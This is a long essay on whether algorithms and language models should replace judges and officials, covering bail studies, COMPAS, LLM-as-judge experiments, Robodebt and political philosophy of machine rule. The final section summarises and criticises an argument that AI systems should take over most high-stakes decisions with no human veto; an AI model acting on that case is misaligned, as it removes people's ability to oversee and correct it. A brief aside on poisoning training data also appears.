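In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested a modern successor to Meehl's equations on bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law at the time, the only risk judges were supposed to consider was that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the decision depended heavily on a prediction.

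The researchers had records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They took defendants whom judges had released and gave a machine-learning program each defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and whether the defendant returned to court. The program learned which combinations of facts went with missed court dates. The researchers then tested it on cases they had kept back. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

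But to do better than the judges, the program would also have to release some people they had jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he was shouting threats in the courtroom. The program uses only his record, so it would rank him as safe, and because he was in jail until his trial, there is no outcome that could show the ranking was wrong.

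The researchers avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases were assigned roughly at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the program can jail the ten it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. The researchers can then compare missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the 80 whom the strict judge released. They don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved, because the program chooses only among people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record. In comparisons of this kind, the program chose whom to jail better than the strict judges did.

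The study's best-known figures come from a bolder simulation, in which the program decides which of all the defendants to jail. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the program could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But the results depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files. "Crime" here also mainly meant failing to appear in court, which is probably not what most people understand by the word.

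Judges may also have had other aims. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that she can look after her children hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. The researchers checked their results against some other aims, such as preventing violence in particular, but no set of records covers everything a judge might reasonably care about.

The simulation also assumes that courts follow the program's ranking, but in practice the ranking is usually only advice. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that this increased releases before trial only slightly, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years.

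In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied whether judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of such information. A court that barred all overrides would improve most of its decisions but lose the help of its best judges. It might do better still to identify those judges and let only them override, though their colleagues would probably resent it.

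### The dispute over COMPAS

Ludwig and Mullainathan point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that the criminal justice system already uses algorithms widely. The most disputed has been COMPAS, a commercial score that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. About 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with fewer than a quarter of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

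Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides were essentially right, as a made-up example can show.

Suppose each defendant in two groups of 100 receives either a high or a low score. In both groups, 70% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers reoffend.

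| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 50 | 20 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 5 | 8 |
| People who never reoffend | 60 | 78 |
| Of these, people with a high score | 15 (25%) | 6 (about 8%) |

A high score indicates the same risk of reoffending in either group, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is about three times as likely to get one as such a person in the other group. Several researchers, including two from the bail team, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can indicate the same risk in both groups and also produce each kind of error equally often in both.

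The proof applies to a judge's hunches as much as to a machine's scores, so it is no reason to prefer judges. If anything, the machine has the advantage that its scores can be checked. ProPublica could not have checked judges' hunches in the same way, because judges don't write them down on a scale from 1 to 10.

COMPAS was also not very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College showed in 2018 that it was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people recruited online who had no legal training. An equation that used only age and the number of previous convictions did equally well. Algorithms compared better with people in later experiments. Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each guess whether it was correct. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues left out this feedback, which real judges seldom get, and people did worse than the algorithms.

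### Language models in place of judges

Language models can read contracts and write judgments, which risk scores can't do, so lawyers have started to ask whether these models could replace judges altogether.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but did not affect GPT-4o, which followed precedent, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. The people in Aristotle's *Politics* who wanted to be ruled by reason without desire would presumably have preferred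 the model to the judges.

The two researchers' next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, summarised in Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on a more ordinary question, which state's law applies after a road accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges followed the law in only 52% of cases. Where the law sets a loose standard rather than a strict rule, a judge has some room to avoid a result that seems unjust. Posner and Saran regard this as a strength of human judges and don't conclude that the judges were careless. In a 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

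This defence of the judges is not very convincing for the road accident experiment. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, so mercy can't easily explain why they departed from the law. Posner himself said in the lecture that some of the judges made factual or legal errors. They may have been following some other idea of fairness, but judges who decide the same case in opposite ways can't all be correcting the same injustice.

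Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, but other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50%. Whether a machine beats a judge therefore depends on the machine, and a ministry may not buy the best one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how far advocates' arguments sway 20 models or set-ups acting as judges, notes that closed models usually perform better. But the offices that install legal decision tools are likely to prefer open models, which they can run on their own computers, for reasons such as security.

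Some of the worst results come from models that are now old. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average, 72% of what they wrote was factually correct, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. One of the strongest was GPT-4.1, which also got half of the road accidents wrong, so the results are weak evidence about its successors. The examiners also noticed that GPT-4.1's answers looked like real judicial documents, and that people outside the profession might have thought a judge had drafted them. This may matter for longer, because bad writing sometimes exposes a bad human judge.

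Choice-of-law rules give a right answer, but much of the law depends on what a "reasonable person" would have done. Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel compared chatbots' judgments of what is reasonable with ordinary people's. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the chatbots' judgments were close to people's in some areas and showed worrying trends in others.

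Models can have human biases too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested them for the halo effect, here meaning extra credit for prestige, and for the tendency to think people more virtuous because someone has wronged them. The models gave less credit for prestige than people did, but more for being a victim.

In his lecture Posner also objected that a model can't reliably explain itself, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. But he also argued that courts have an "official story", and that judges' published reasons differ from how they actually decide. If that is right, the objection applies to judges as well as models. But when a judge's reasons look false, we can question her, deny her promotion or remove her, and other judges can overrule her. Posner thinks this structure would be hard to replicate with machines.

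### How much the wording matters

A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, but language models choose their words partly at random. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found in 2025 that leading models sometimes gave different answers about who should win a hard case when asked exactly the same question again, even with the randomness set as low as possible. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* also reports that answers varied between runs, and that one model, Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer.

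Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. This already matters in court, where an American appeals judge has asked a chatbot whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the case was decided on other grounds. The law professor Jonathan Choi found in 2025 that models' answers to questions of legal meaning depended heavily on phrasing, which would let a judge try different wordings until one produced the outcome they wanted. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports the opposite. Its results stayed similar across model families, settings and prompts, and the models disagreed with one another much less than people did. It also argues that Choi's results are hard to interpret because he used two measures of confidence that sharply disagreed. The evidence on wording is therefore mixed, and anyone who wants to install a model would have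 to test that particular model on the job it would do.

An agency could use one official wording for every claimant, which would make the answers more consistent. But if that wording happened to encourage refusals, it would do so in every case, replacing random variation with a consistent bias against claimants.

Asking several models and taking a vote may not help much. Averaging officials' judgments works when their errors are independent, but different models learn from much the same text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three models with three people as graders of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 with one another on how comprehensive the reasoning was, and the people scored 0.09. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human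 consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The paper notes that "reliability is not validity", but three people who barely agree don't provide much of a standard, and no grader could have matched their consensus closely. The models clearly share a pattern, and we can't tell from this study whether it is a bad one.

### Forecasting politics

A government also needs to predict events, and Tetlock's experts were no better at that than simple rules. Machines have improved at it quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, in which models and people estimate the probability of future events, including political ones. The test uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities when an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

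In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, at 0.081 and the best language model at the time at 0.101, where lower is better. Extrapolating the trend, it expected the models to catch up in about November 2026, so the two may be roughly level by now. Most officials are not superforecasters, so a minister who consulted such a model would probably get better forecasts than her own department gives her.

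A minister deciding whether to raise a tax would still need to know what will happen if she raises it and what will happen if she doesn't, and only one of these will ever occur. As with bail, nobody sees the outcome of the rejected option. The bail researchers could compare many judges who had treated similar defendants differently, but a country has one finance minister at a time. A model's good record of predicting election winners is some evidence that it understands politics, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what a new tax would do.

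### When every error leans the same way

Suppose the right sentence for some offence is 10 months. Three judges would give 6, 10 and 14 months, and a machine always gives 13. The judges' squared errors are 16, 0 and 16, so their mean squared error is 32/3, or about 10.7. The machine's is 3², or 9, so by the usual measure the machine is more accurate.

If 3,000 offenders go to court and each of the three judges sentences a third of them, 1,000 people serve four months too long, 1,000 serve four months too little and 1,000 serve the right time. If the machine sentences them, all 3,000 serve three months too long. The judges' sentences add up to 4,000 months of undeserved prison, and the machine's add up to 9,000. Whether the machine is better depends on whether we mind undeserved prison more than undeserved leniency.

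A machine's mistake is also harder to notice. When human judges are inconsistent, an offender who gets 14 months can point to someone who got 6 for the same thing, and his lawyer can build an appeal on it. If a machine wrongly gives every such offender 13 months, there is no lighter sentence to point to, so the sentence looks fair.

A good argument for the machine is that its error is easier to correct than those of the three judges. Once somebody finds out that it adds three months, a programmer can subtract them, and every later sentence will be right. But this requires somebody to know that the right answer was 10, which nobody can tell from the consistency of the machine's sentences. And averaging the independent decisions of just two judges reduces the mean squared error to about 5.3, well below the machine's 9.

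Australia made a mistake of this kind with a program known as Robodebt. From the mid-2010s the government used it to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. The program took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Spread over the year, her A$13,000 would become A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would have to prove that she hadn't.

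Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year. At its peak, the automated system handled about that many a week. In 2021, the federal judge who approved a settlement put the unlawful claims at about A$1.73 billion, against some 433,000 people. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Michigan had a similar experience with MIDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. According to *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), it charged more than 40,000 people with fraud and billed them for about five times their original benefits, and 93% of the charges were wrong.

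Neither system was anything like GPT-5. Robodebt's central mistake was a piece of arithmetic, and a clerk following the same instruction on paper would have got the same wrong answer. People can therefore fairly be blamed for these disasters. But automation removed both a chance to notice the error and a limit on the damage. A clerk who does the sum by hand may notice by the tenth case that the students keep producing genuine payslips, and even if she doesn't, she can process only so many cases.

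Language models would be less likely to misunderstand a payslip, but they could all fail at once in new ways. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a panel where a speaker cited work by Google researchers on planting falsehoods in training data. For about $60, someone can buy expired web addresses and put false material there for developers to collect. If every benefits office used the same model, one planted falsehood could affect all of them.

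### Choosing what counts as success

All these comparisons need a score, and people have to decide what it measures. Sometimes they choose something because it is easy to count. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, including Mullainathan of the bail team, published a study of an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers were using to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, which it did well. But cost was the wrong thing to predict, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

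Risk scores have a related weakness. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records mostly show whom the police arrested. Police catch more offenders in districts they patrol more, so a program trained on arrests will rate the people who live there as more dangerous than equally law-abiding people elsewhere, even if it is given more data of the same kind.

The companies that build language models make many of these choices. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape the models' output, which makes the models unreliable authorities even on what ordinary words mean. If a state built its own model instead, its officials would make the choices.

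Sometimes there is no right answer for a machine to find. The federal judges in the 1979 sentencing study disagreed about what punishment was for, and a machine can't settle that by being accurate. If two men convicted of robbery, aged 19 and 50, have the same criminal record, a machine designed to prevent further robberies would lock up the 19-year-old for longer, because young men reoffend more often. A machine designed to give people what they deserve would give them equal sentences, or give the younger man a shorter one because he is less mature. Even if both machines did their jobs perfectly, somebody would still have to choose which one the courts should use.

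## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

According to the third step of the substitution argument, if people have agreed on what a court or a ministry is for, and a machine does that job better than the officials, the machine should decide. Some philosophers think citizens have a right to competent government, and that this right can justify changing who governs. Others think good judgement gives nobody authority unless the people under that authority have reason to accept it.

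### Brennan's competence principle

In his book *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, rule by those who know more or judge better. He compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that convicts a man of murder without paying attention to the evidence, or because the jurors dislike his religion. Such a jury wrongs the man even if he happens to be guilty. Brennan thinks the comparison holds because an electorate's choices can also take away people's liberty or lives, and nobody can opt out of them.

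His competence principle generalises from such cases. He holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions that are incompetent or made in bad faith. We therefore ought, presumptively, to replace an incompetent way of making political decisions with a competent one.

The principle requires competence, not the best judgement available. A patient can complain about an incompetent surgeon, but not about a competent one just because a slightly better one works in the next town. A Colombian asylum applicant in Miami whose case went to the judge with the 5% grant rate may well have had grounds to complain of incompetence. But if officials are already competent, nobody has a right to be governed by a machine just because its judgement is slightly better.

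Brennan claims only that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, not that competent people have a right to rule. If passengers throw a drunk driver off a bus, that doesn't make the most sober passenger the new driver. They still need a way to choose one, and Brennan's competence principle doesn't provide it.

### A duty to consult the machine

Some defenders of machine advice use Brennan's principle to argue for a duty to consult machines rather than for machine rule. They assume that officials owe the public the best decisions they can make with the abilities and resources they have. Good intentions are not enough, because well-meaning officials have started wars and kept people poor. Officials must also choose good methods, and they must use a provably better method unless they have an overriding reason not to. So once an ethically sound AI system exists that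 provably judges better than people do, officials will have a duty to consult it on all public business and to review their own opinions in light of its suggestions. Until then, they may experiment with such systems but have no duty to use them.

This duty is easy to accept because it requires so little. Paul Meehl, who started the comparison of experts with equations, wrote in 1986 that feeling "warmer and cuddlier" is a "shabby excuse" for using a less accurate method. A minister who refuses even to read a good forecast because a computer produced it has no better excuse.

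It is harder to see why the duty should stop at consultation. Its defenders say that they don't want machines to take over government, at least for now, and that people who live in democracies are attached to democracy. But suppose a minister consults a provably better system, reads its advice with care and then overrules it on a hunch. She has used the worse method, which is wrong under the argument's own premises. Such cases are realistic, since most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did. The premises therefore support a duty to obey, unless there is an overriding reason to protect her freedom to decide. Defenders who reject a duty to obey have to give that reason, and it can't be the quality of the decisions.

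Requiring the system to be ethically sound also involves political choices that are easy to miss. Some researchers propose systems whose designers specify how much of one objective to give up for another. In the early 1970s the decision analyst Ralph Keeney used a similar method, without automation, on plans for an airport in Mexico City, weighing money and traffic against noise and the displacement of residents. Whoever decides how many families may lose their homes to reduce noise for the rest of the city has already made a large part of the decision before a machine is used.

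### When nobody can tell which decision was best

Big political decisions rarely repeat, so defenders of the duty to consult need a way to show that a machine chose well. They borrow a test from Philip Tetlock, under which we may call a policy great if we can imagine only worse outcomes without it. Computer simulations could make the test more rigorous by rerunning events with some facts changed. But supporters of a war can always imagine something worse than the war, and a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about cause and effect.

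They also reply, more boldly, that the machine only had to decide better than a small group of people, not perfectly. If we can't easily tell whether it chose the best option, they argue, we can't easily tell that it did meaningful damage either.

People can judge how a decision has affected them without knowing which policy was best for the country. Suppose a machine orders a dam, and the reservoir floods a valley where 600 people live. Experts may never agree whether the dam was better than a gas-fired power station or a smaller dam upstream. But the 600 people know that they have lost their homes and whether anyone compensated them. They can compare their lives now with their lives before, or with what the state owed them.

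A defender might answer that "damage" here means only a worse result than people would have achieved. On that reading the reply is fair, but it undermines the argument it was meant to defend, because the duty to consult applies only to a provably better machine. If nobody can tell that the machine did worse than people would have done, nobody can tell that it did better.

The machine could perhaps earn trust on decisions we can check, and we could then listen to it on those we can't. We already treat people this way. If a civil servant's forecasts of tax receipts have been good for years, we listen to her on harder questions. A good record is a sensible reason to take the machine's advice seriously, but a much weaker reason to obey it, because choosing between hospitals and prisons involves more than forecasting.

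### Experts and bosses

The American philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known objection to rule by the wise in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. An accountant may know best how his client should spend her salary, for example, but that doesn't give him the right to decide for her.

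Estlund argues that authority also needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Suppose a country gives university graduates extra votes. Graduates are on average richer than other people, and they may favour their own interests without noticing. Statisticians could adjust the count for income, race and sex, but the graduates might still share some bias that nobody has identified. Someone could reasonably reject the scheme for this reason, even if graduates would govern better.

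A machine belongs to no social class, but people can suspect it on similar grounds, because the company that trained it may have given it leanings that no test has yet revealed.

Critics reply that democracy fails the same requirement, since many thoughtful people, including Brennan, reject majority rule. Estlund answers that equal votes don't place any particular person above another, so they need less justification than a ranking of citizens by wisdom. He also holds that democracy must make better decisions than chance would, because otherwise a government could toss coins, which would be just as fair and cost much less.

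The requirement is more vulnerable on the question of who counts as reasonable. If nearly everyone does, some reasonable person will object to every possible government, and none will be legitimate. If the standard is strict, a supporter of machine rule can say that anyone who still distrusts a thoroughly tested system is unreasonable. Estlund's narrower point still holds, that being right is not enough to give someone a right to rule. But it leaves open whether a population could knowingly choose a machine as its ruler.

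A vote of that kind would give the machine an authorisation that good judgement alone can't. The philosopher Joe Slater ties authorisation to understanding, which raises a doubt about whether voters can authorise a system they don't understand. People do consent to things they only partly understand, such as surgery, but a patient's consent covers only the agreed operation and doesn't allow the surgeon to remove a second organ because it seems wise.

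Lechterman asks whether machines like his "algocrat" could one day make democracy obsolete. The answer depends on what democracy is for. If it is only a tool for getting decent laws and removing bad leaders peacefully, a better tool could replace it. But if an equal vote is also a way of treating people as equals, better laws would not make up for losing it.

### Government that nobody can follow

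Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, models an argument about computers on Estlund's. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and limit people's chances to take part in public decisions and understand them. Officials may still be present, but a tax inspector who can stop a program's summonses is little protection if she can't understand why it chose the people it summoned.

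Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. A court would not be legitimate if it mistreated its witnesses, even if its verdicts were accurate, or if its verdicts were plainly disastrous, even if it treated everyone with respect. He holds that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

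Danaher's example is a storage system in some of Amazon's warehouses. The program puts each new item wherever there is free space, so a kettle may sit between a novel and a box of nappies. This saves space and speeds up orders, a purpose everybody can understand. But a worker who needs the kettle can find it only by following the route the program gives her. Danaher fears that government could become like this through a series of small, sensible steps.

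In his view, if the state is to treat citizens as equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors its programs rely on. They don't need to know every line of code, but it would not be enough to tell them that a program looks for likely tax evaders. Such scrutiny is hard to arrange because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, machine-learning systems form their own rules, and new programs feed into older ones until nobody understands the whole. If a few programmers do understand it, they become an elite of the kind Estlund objected to.

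### Resistance and accommodation

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to fight such systems politically and even to sabotage them. Danaher doubts this "resistance" would work, since the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also doubts it would be right, since understaffed tax agencies, for example, can use algorithms to find evaders whose unpaid tax would fund public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion, and suggests that privileged people may prefer human profilers because they expect the bias to favour them. Danaher does not go that far, because programmers can write their own biases into a system, but he thinks gains in fairness and accuracy may sometimes outweigh a loss of understanding.

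He then considers four forms of "accommodation", which would keep the algorithms and restore people's role in the decisions. The first is human review. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer can't check reasoning she doesn't understand. If the law allows only systems that specialists can follow, citizens and courts will have to trust the specialists.

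The second is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants. This might reduce the gap between citizens and experts, but it wouldn't help with a system that even the most gifted person couldn't understand. The third is to film officials. This could catch those who are rude or dishonest, but filming a tax office won't show why its program chose a particular taxpayer.

The fourth is to give everyone a personal AI assistant that can explain the government's systems. Danaher objects that most people would depend on someone else to build it, and that they might start deferring to it. He points to the human-computer chess teams of the time, in which the best human players were not the best partners because they were too inclined to overrule the machine.

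Millions of people now have an assistant of roughly this kind. It can put an official letter into plain language within seconds, which helps people who have to appeal. But it usually has access only to the letter, not the program behind it, so its explanation may be clear but untrue.

Danaher's most hopeful suggestion is to combine a law permitting only systems that an expert could understand with enhancements that bring ordinary citizens up to the expert's level. He is not very hopeful about it because, although the law could change fairly soon, suitable enhancements may never arrive.

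### Whether opacity is the real fault

Several writers think that Danaher asks too much or misidentifies the problem. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many public systems use simple methods, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, and that researchers have promising ways to explain particular outputs of the complicated ones. Opacity may therefore be a smaller problem than he supposes. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, worries about the consequences of Danaher's argument for social justice and finds good reasons for governments to keep using algorithmic advice.

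Human government is opaque too. Few voters or ministers could explain how a finance ministry models the economy. Danaher accepts this but regards this opacity as a compromise that we should overcome if we can, not as a standard for new systems to meet.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity takes away a government's legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the duties that rulers owe the public. A navy can keep the positions of its submarines secret without becoming illegitimate. But if a tax office keeps the reasons for its decisions secret, taxpayers can't use their right to appeal, because they don't know what to dispute.

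England's school results in 2020 support the view that opacity is not the whole problem. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator set A-level grades with a formula that relied heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. The regulator published a long technical account of the formula, so a patient student could find out how it worked. Students objected to having their futures depend on other people's results, and the government abandoned the formula within a week.

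Volkov then argues that algorithmic rulers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them. He concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for their objection, not that such rule is legitimate.

One answer is that the duties belong to the state. If the law requires a landlord to give reasons for an eviction, he still has that duty when he lets a program choose which tenants to evict. This answer works as long as people remain in charge of the machine. If machines replaced human rulers entirely, there might be nobody left who owes the taxpayer a reason, but she would still seem to have a complaint, and her position would seem to be worse.

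*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on the subject. Whether a system is legitimate is a separate question from whether it works well. A fair and accurate system may lack legitimacy because a minister installed it without legal power, while a parliament acting within its rights may install an unfair or inaccurate one.

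### Accountability

When a minister's decision ruins someone's business, the owner can at least demand that the minister answer for it. Defenders of the duty to consult accept that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, but they don't think this matters much. They say we hold people accountable either because wrongdoers deserve to suffer or because we want to deter others from doing the same. In their view, making people suffer does little to improve anyone's life, and correction prevents repeated mistakes more reliably than deterrence does, because engineers can use one mistake to adjust every similar system, whereas politicians often repeat their predecessors' mistakes.

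Concentrating on causes rather than culprits can help, and flying has become much safer partly because accident investigators do this. But a correction requires somebody with power over the system to admit the error and want to fix it. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt's averaging of incomes at any time, but it kept the scheme going for years while claimants complained. The people who needed deterring were those in government who controlled the program.

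*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites four reasons, identified decades ago by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, why people responsible for computer systems escape blame. So many people build and run a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Everyone expects software to have bugs, so developers have an excuse for not preventing them. People blame the computer when things go wrong, and developers refuse to answer for their products. If engineers only correct the program, a department that bought it carelessly can buy the next one the same way.

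Accountability also has purposes other than punishment and deterrence. A mother whose benefits stop by mistake may want someone to explain why, admit the mistake, apologise and pay her what she is owed. She gets none of this if the program merely treats next year's claimants correctly. A government can meet her need by naming an official who must respond to people the machine has harmed. Albania raised this issue in an unusual form in 2025, when it made an AI system a minister. The official must also have had the power to prevent the harm, because otherwise the official is only a scapegoat.

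Voters can dismiss a government without proving that it made a mistake, perhaps because they now want something different. An election can therefore change a government's goals, whereas correcting a machine brings it closer to the goals it already has. A law could end the machine's mandate every four years unless voters renewed it. That would preserve much of this power to dismiss a ruler, provided that enough people still knew how to run the country if voters said no.

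Defenders can fairly reply that human accountability is often poor. A minister may have moved to another job by the time her policy fails, and voters sometimes punish governments for droughts. But these failures are as much a reason to improve accountability as to give it up.

All this happens after the damage, but the legal scholar Michael Livermore points to officials' ability to resist as a safeguard that works earlier. A ruler who orders something monstrous needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some may refuse, stall or leak the order to a newspaper. A program would carry it out at once unless its designers had given it grounds for refusing. But resistance can also obstruct good government. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954, Southern officials resisted for years. Whether we should want obedient machines in place of officials depends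 on how much we trust whoever gives the orders.

### Machines that serve human goals

One way to reduce the conflict with democracy is to let people choose the goals and let the machine find the means. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) examines an extreme version. Sætra uses "technocracy" to mean giving power to experts in science and technology rather than in politics. He then replaces these experts with a "magical decision box", an AI system that makes better policy than people can but whose reasoning they can't follow.

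He argues that politics should first establish a society's fundamental values, and that the best policies, judged by those values, should then take effect. If an AI system is better than people at finding these policies, he concludes, we should use it.

Sætra tests the proposal against five objections: that people need political activity to flourish, that government without participation lacks legitimacy, that machines should not make decisions affecting people's lives, that nobody could see how the machine reasons, and that nobody would be accountable. He concludes that none of them defeats it as long as people control the society's direction and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also thinks it might revive democracy, because the public would have to discuss what it wants.

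Goals and means are hard to separate. Suppose voters tell the machine to reduce poverty, and define a poor household, as many statisticians do, as one with less than 60% of the median income. A recession that lowers the median can then reduce measured poverty without making any poor family better off. To rule this out, voters would have to say how much growth they would give up for how much equality, whether pensioners matter more than children, and so on. Writing safe instructions would therefore require voters to do much of the governing themselves. People also change their minds about a goal when they see what they must give up for it. Sætra himself accepts that technical questions are political too.

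His defence is best read as a challenge to democrats to explain why democracy is good instead of assuming it is. According to a University of Oslo summary of one of his talks, he thinks that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need new and stronger arguments for it. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that every society mixes technocracy with democracy and advises against going "all out".

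### Handing decisions to morally reflective AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) would let machines work out the goals as well. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, identifies the pseudonymous writer as Matthew Adelstein. He argues that future AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and that they should then make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks they should study moral philosophy carefully and change their priorities when the arguments are good enough, rather than simply apply our present values.

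Adelstein doesn't think present systems qualify. Before handing over power, Adelstein says, we should have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values and otherwise stable in what they want. Before they take over most decisions, they should also be much more intelligent than people and have a record of success in smaller jobs, such as running a company.

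He wants reflective systems because every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, and ours is unlikely to be an exception. If the ancient Egyptians had been able to impose their values on all later generations, we would think it a disaster. He guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by the correct view, and that a future with no moral guidance would have less than a tenth of that, a loss of more than 99% of the possible value. These guesses explain why he is prepared to accept large political drawbacks.

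He responds to the charge that this would disenfranchise humanity partly by suggesting that taking part in democracy may be valuable only for its results. He notes that we already let representatives decide for us, and that we don't let children vote or ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because voters choose their representatives and can dismiss them, children can vote once they grow up, and competent adults can refuse a cancer treatment even if they know nothing about cancer.

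He also argues that most future minds may be digital, and that human rule would exclude them. If AI systems had political rights, their numbers would eventually give them control by ordinary democratic means. This argument differs from the rest of the essay because digital minds could come to power this way even if they judged no better than we do. A being that deserves a vote because it has interests deserves one whether it is wise or foolish, just as a person does.

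Adelstein rejects a human veto over the machines' decisions. Letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play. But Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, while people who disagree about politics often disagree about the goal. Adelstein partly accepts this, since he expects people to dislike the most important moral advice, for example about the suffering of wild animals. He thinks they would ignore it, and that this is a reason not to leave them in charge. Plato's stranger gave much the same defence of the physician who forces the right treatment on an unwilling patient. Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss applies to both arguments.

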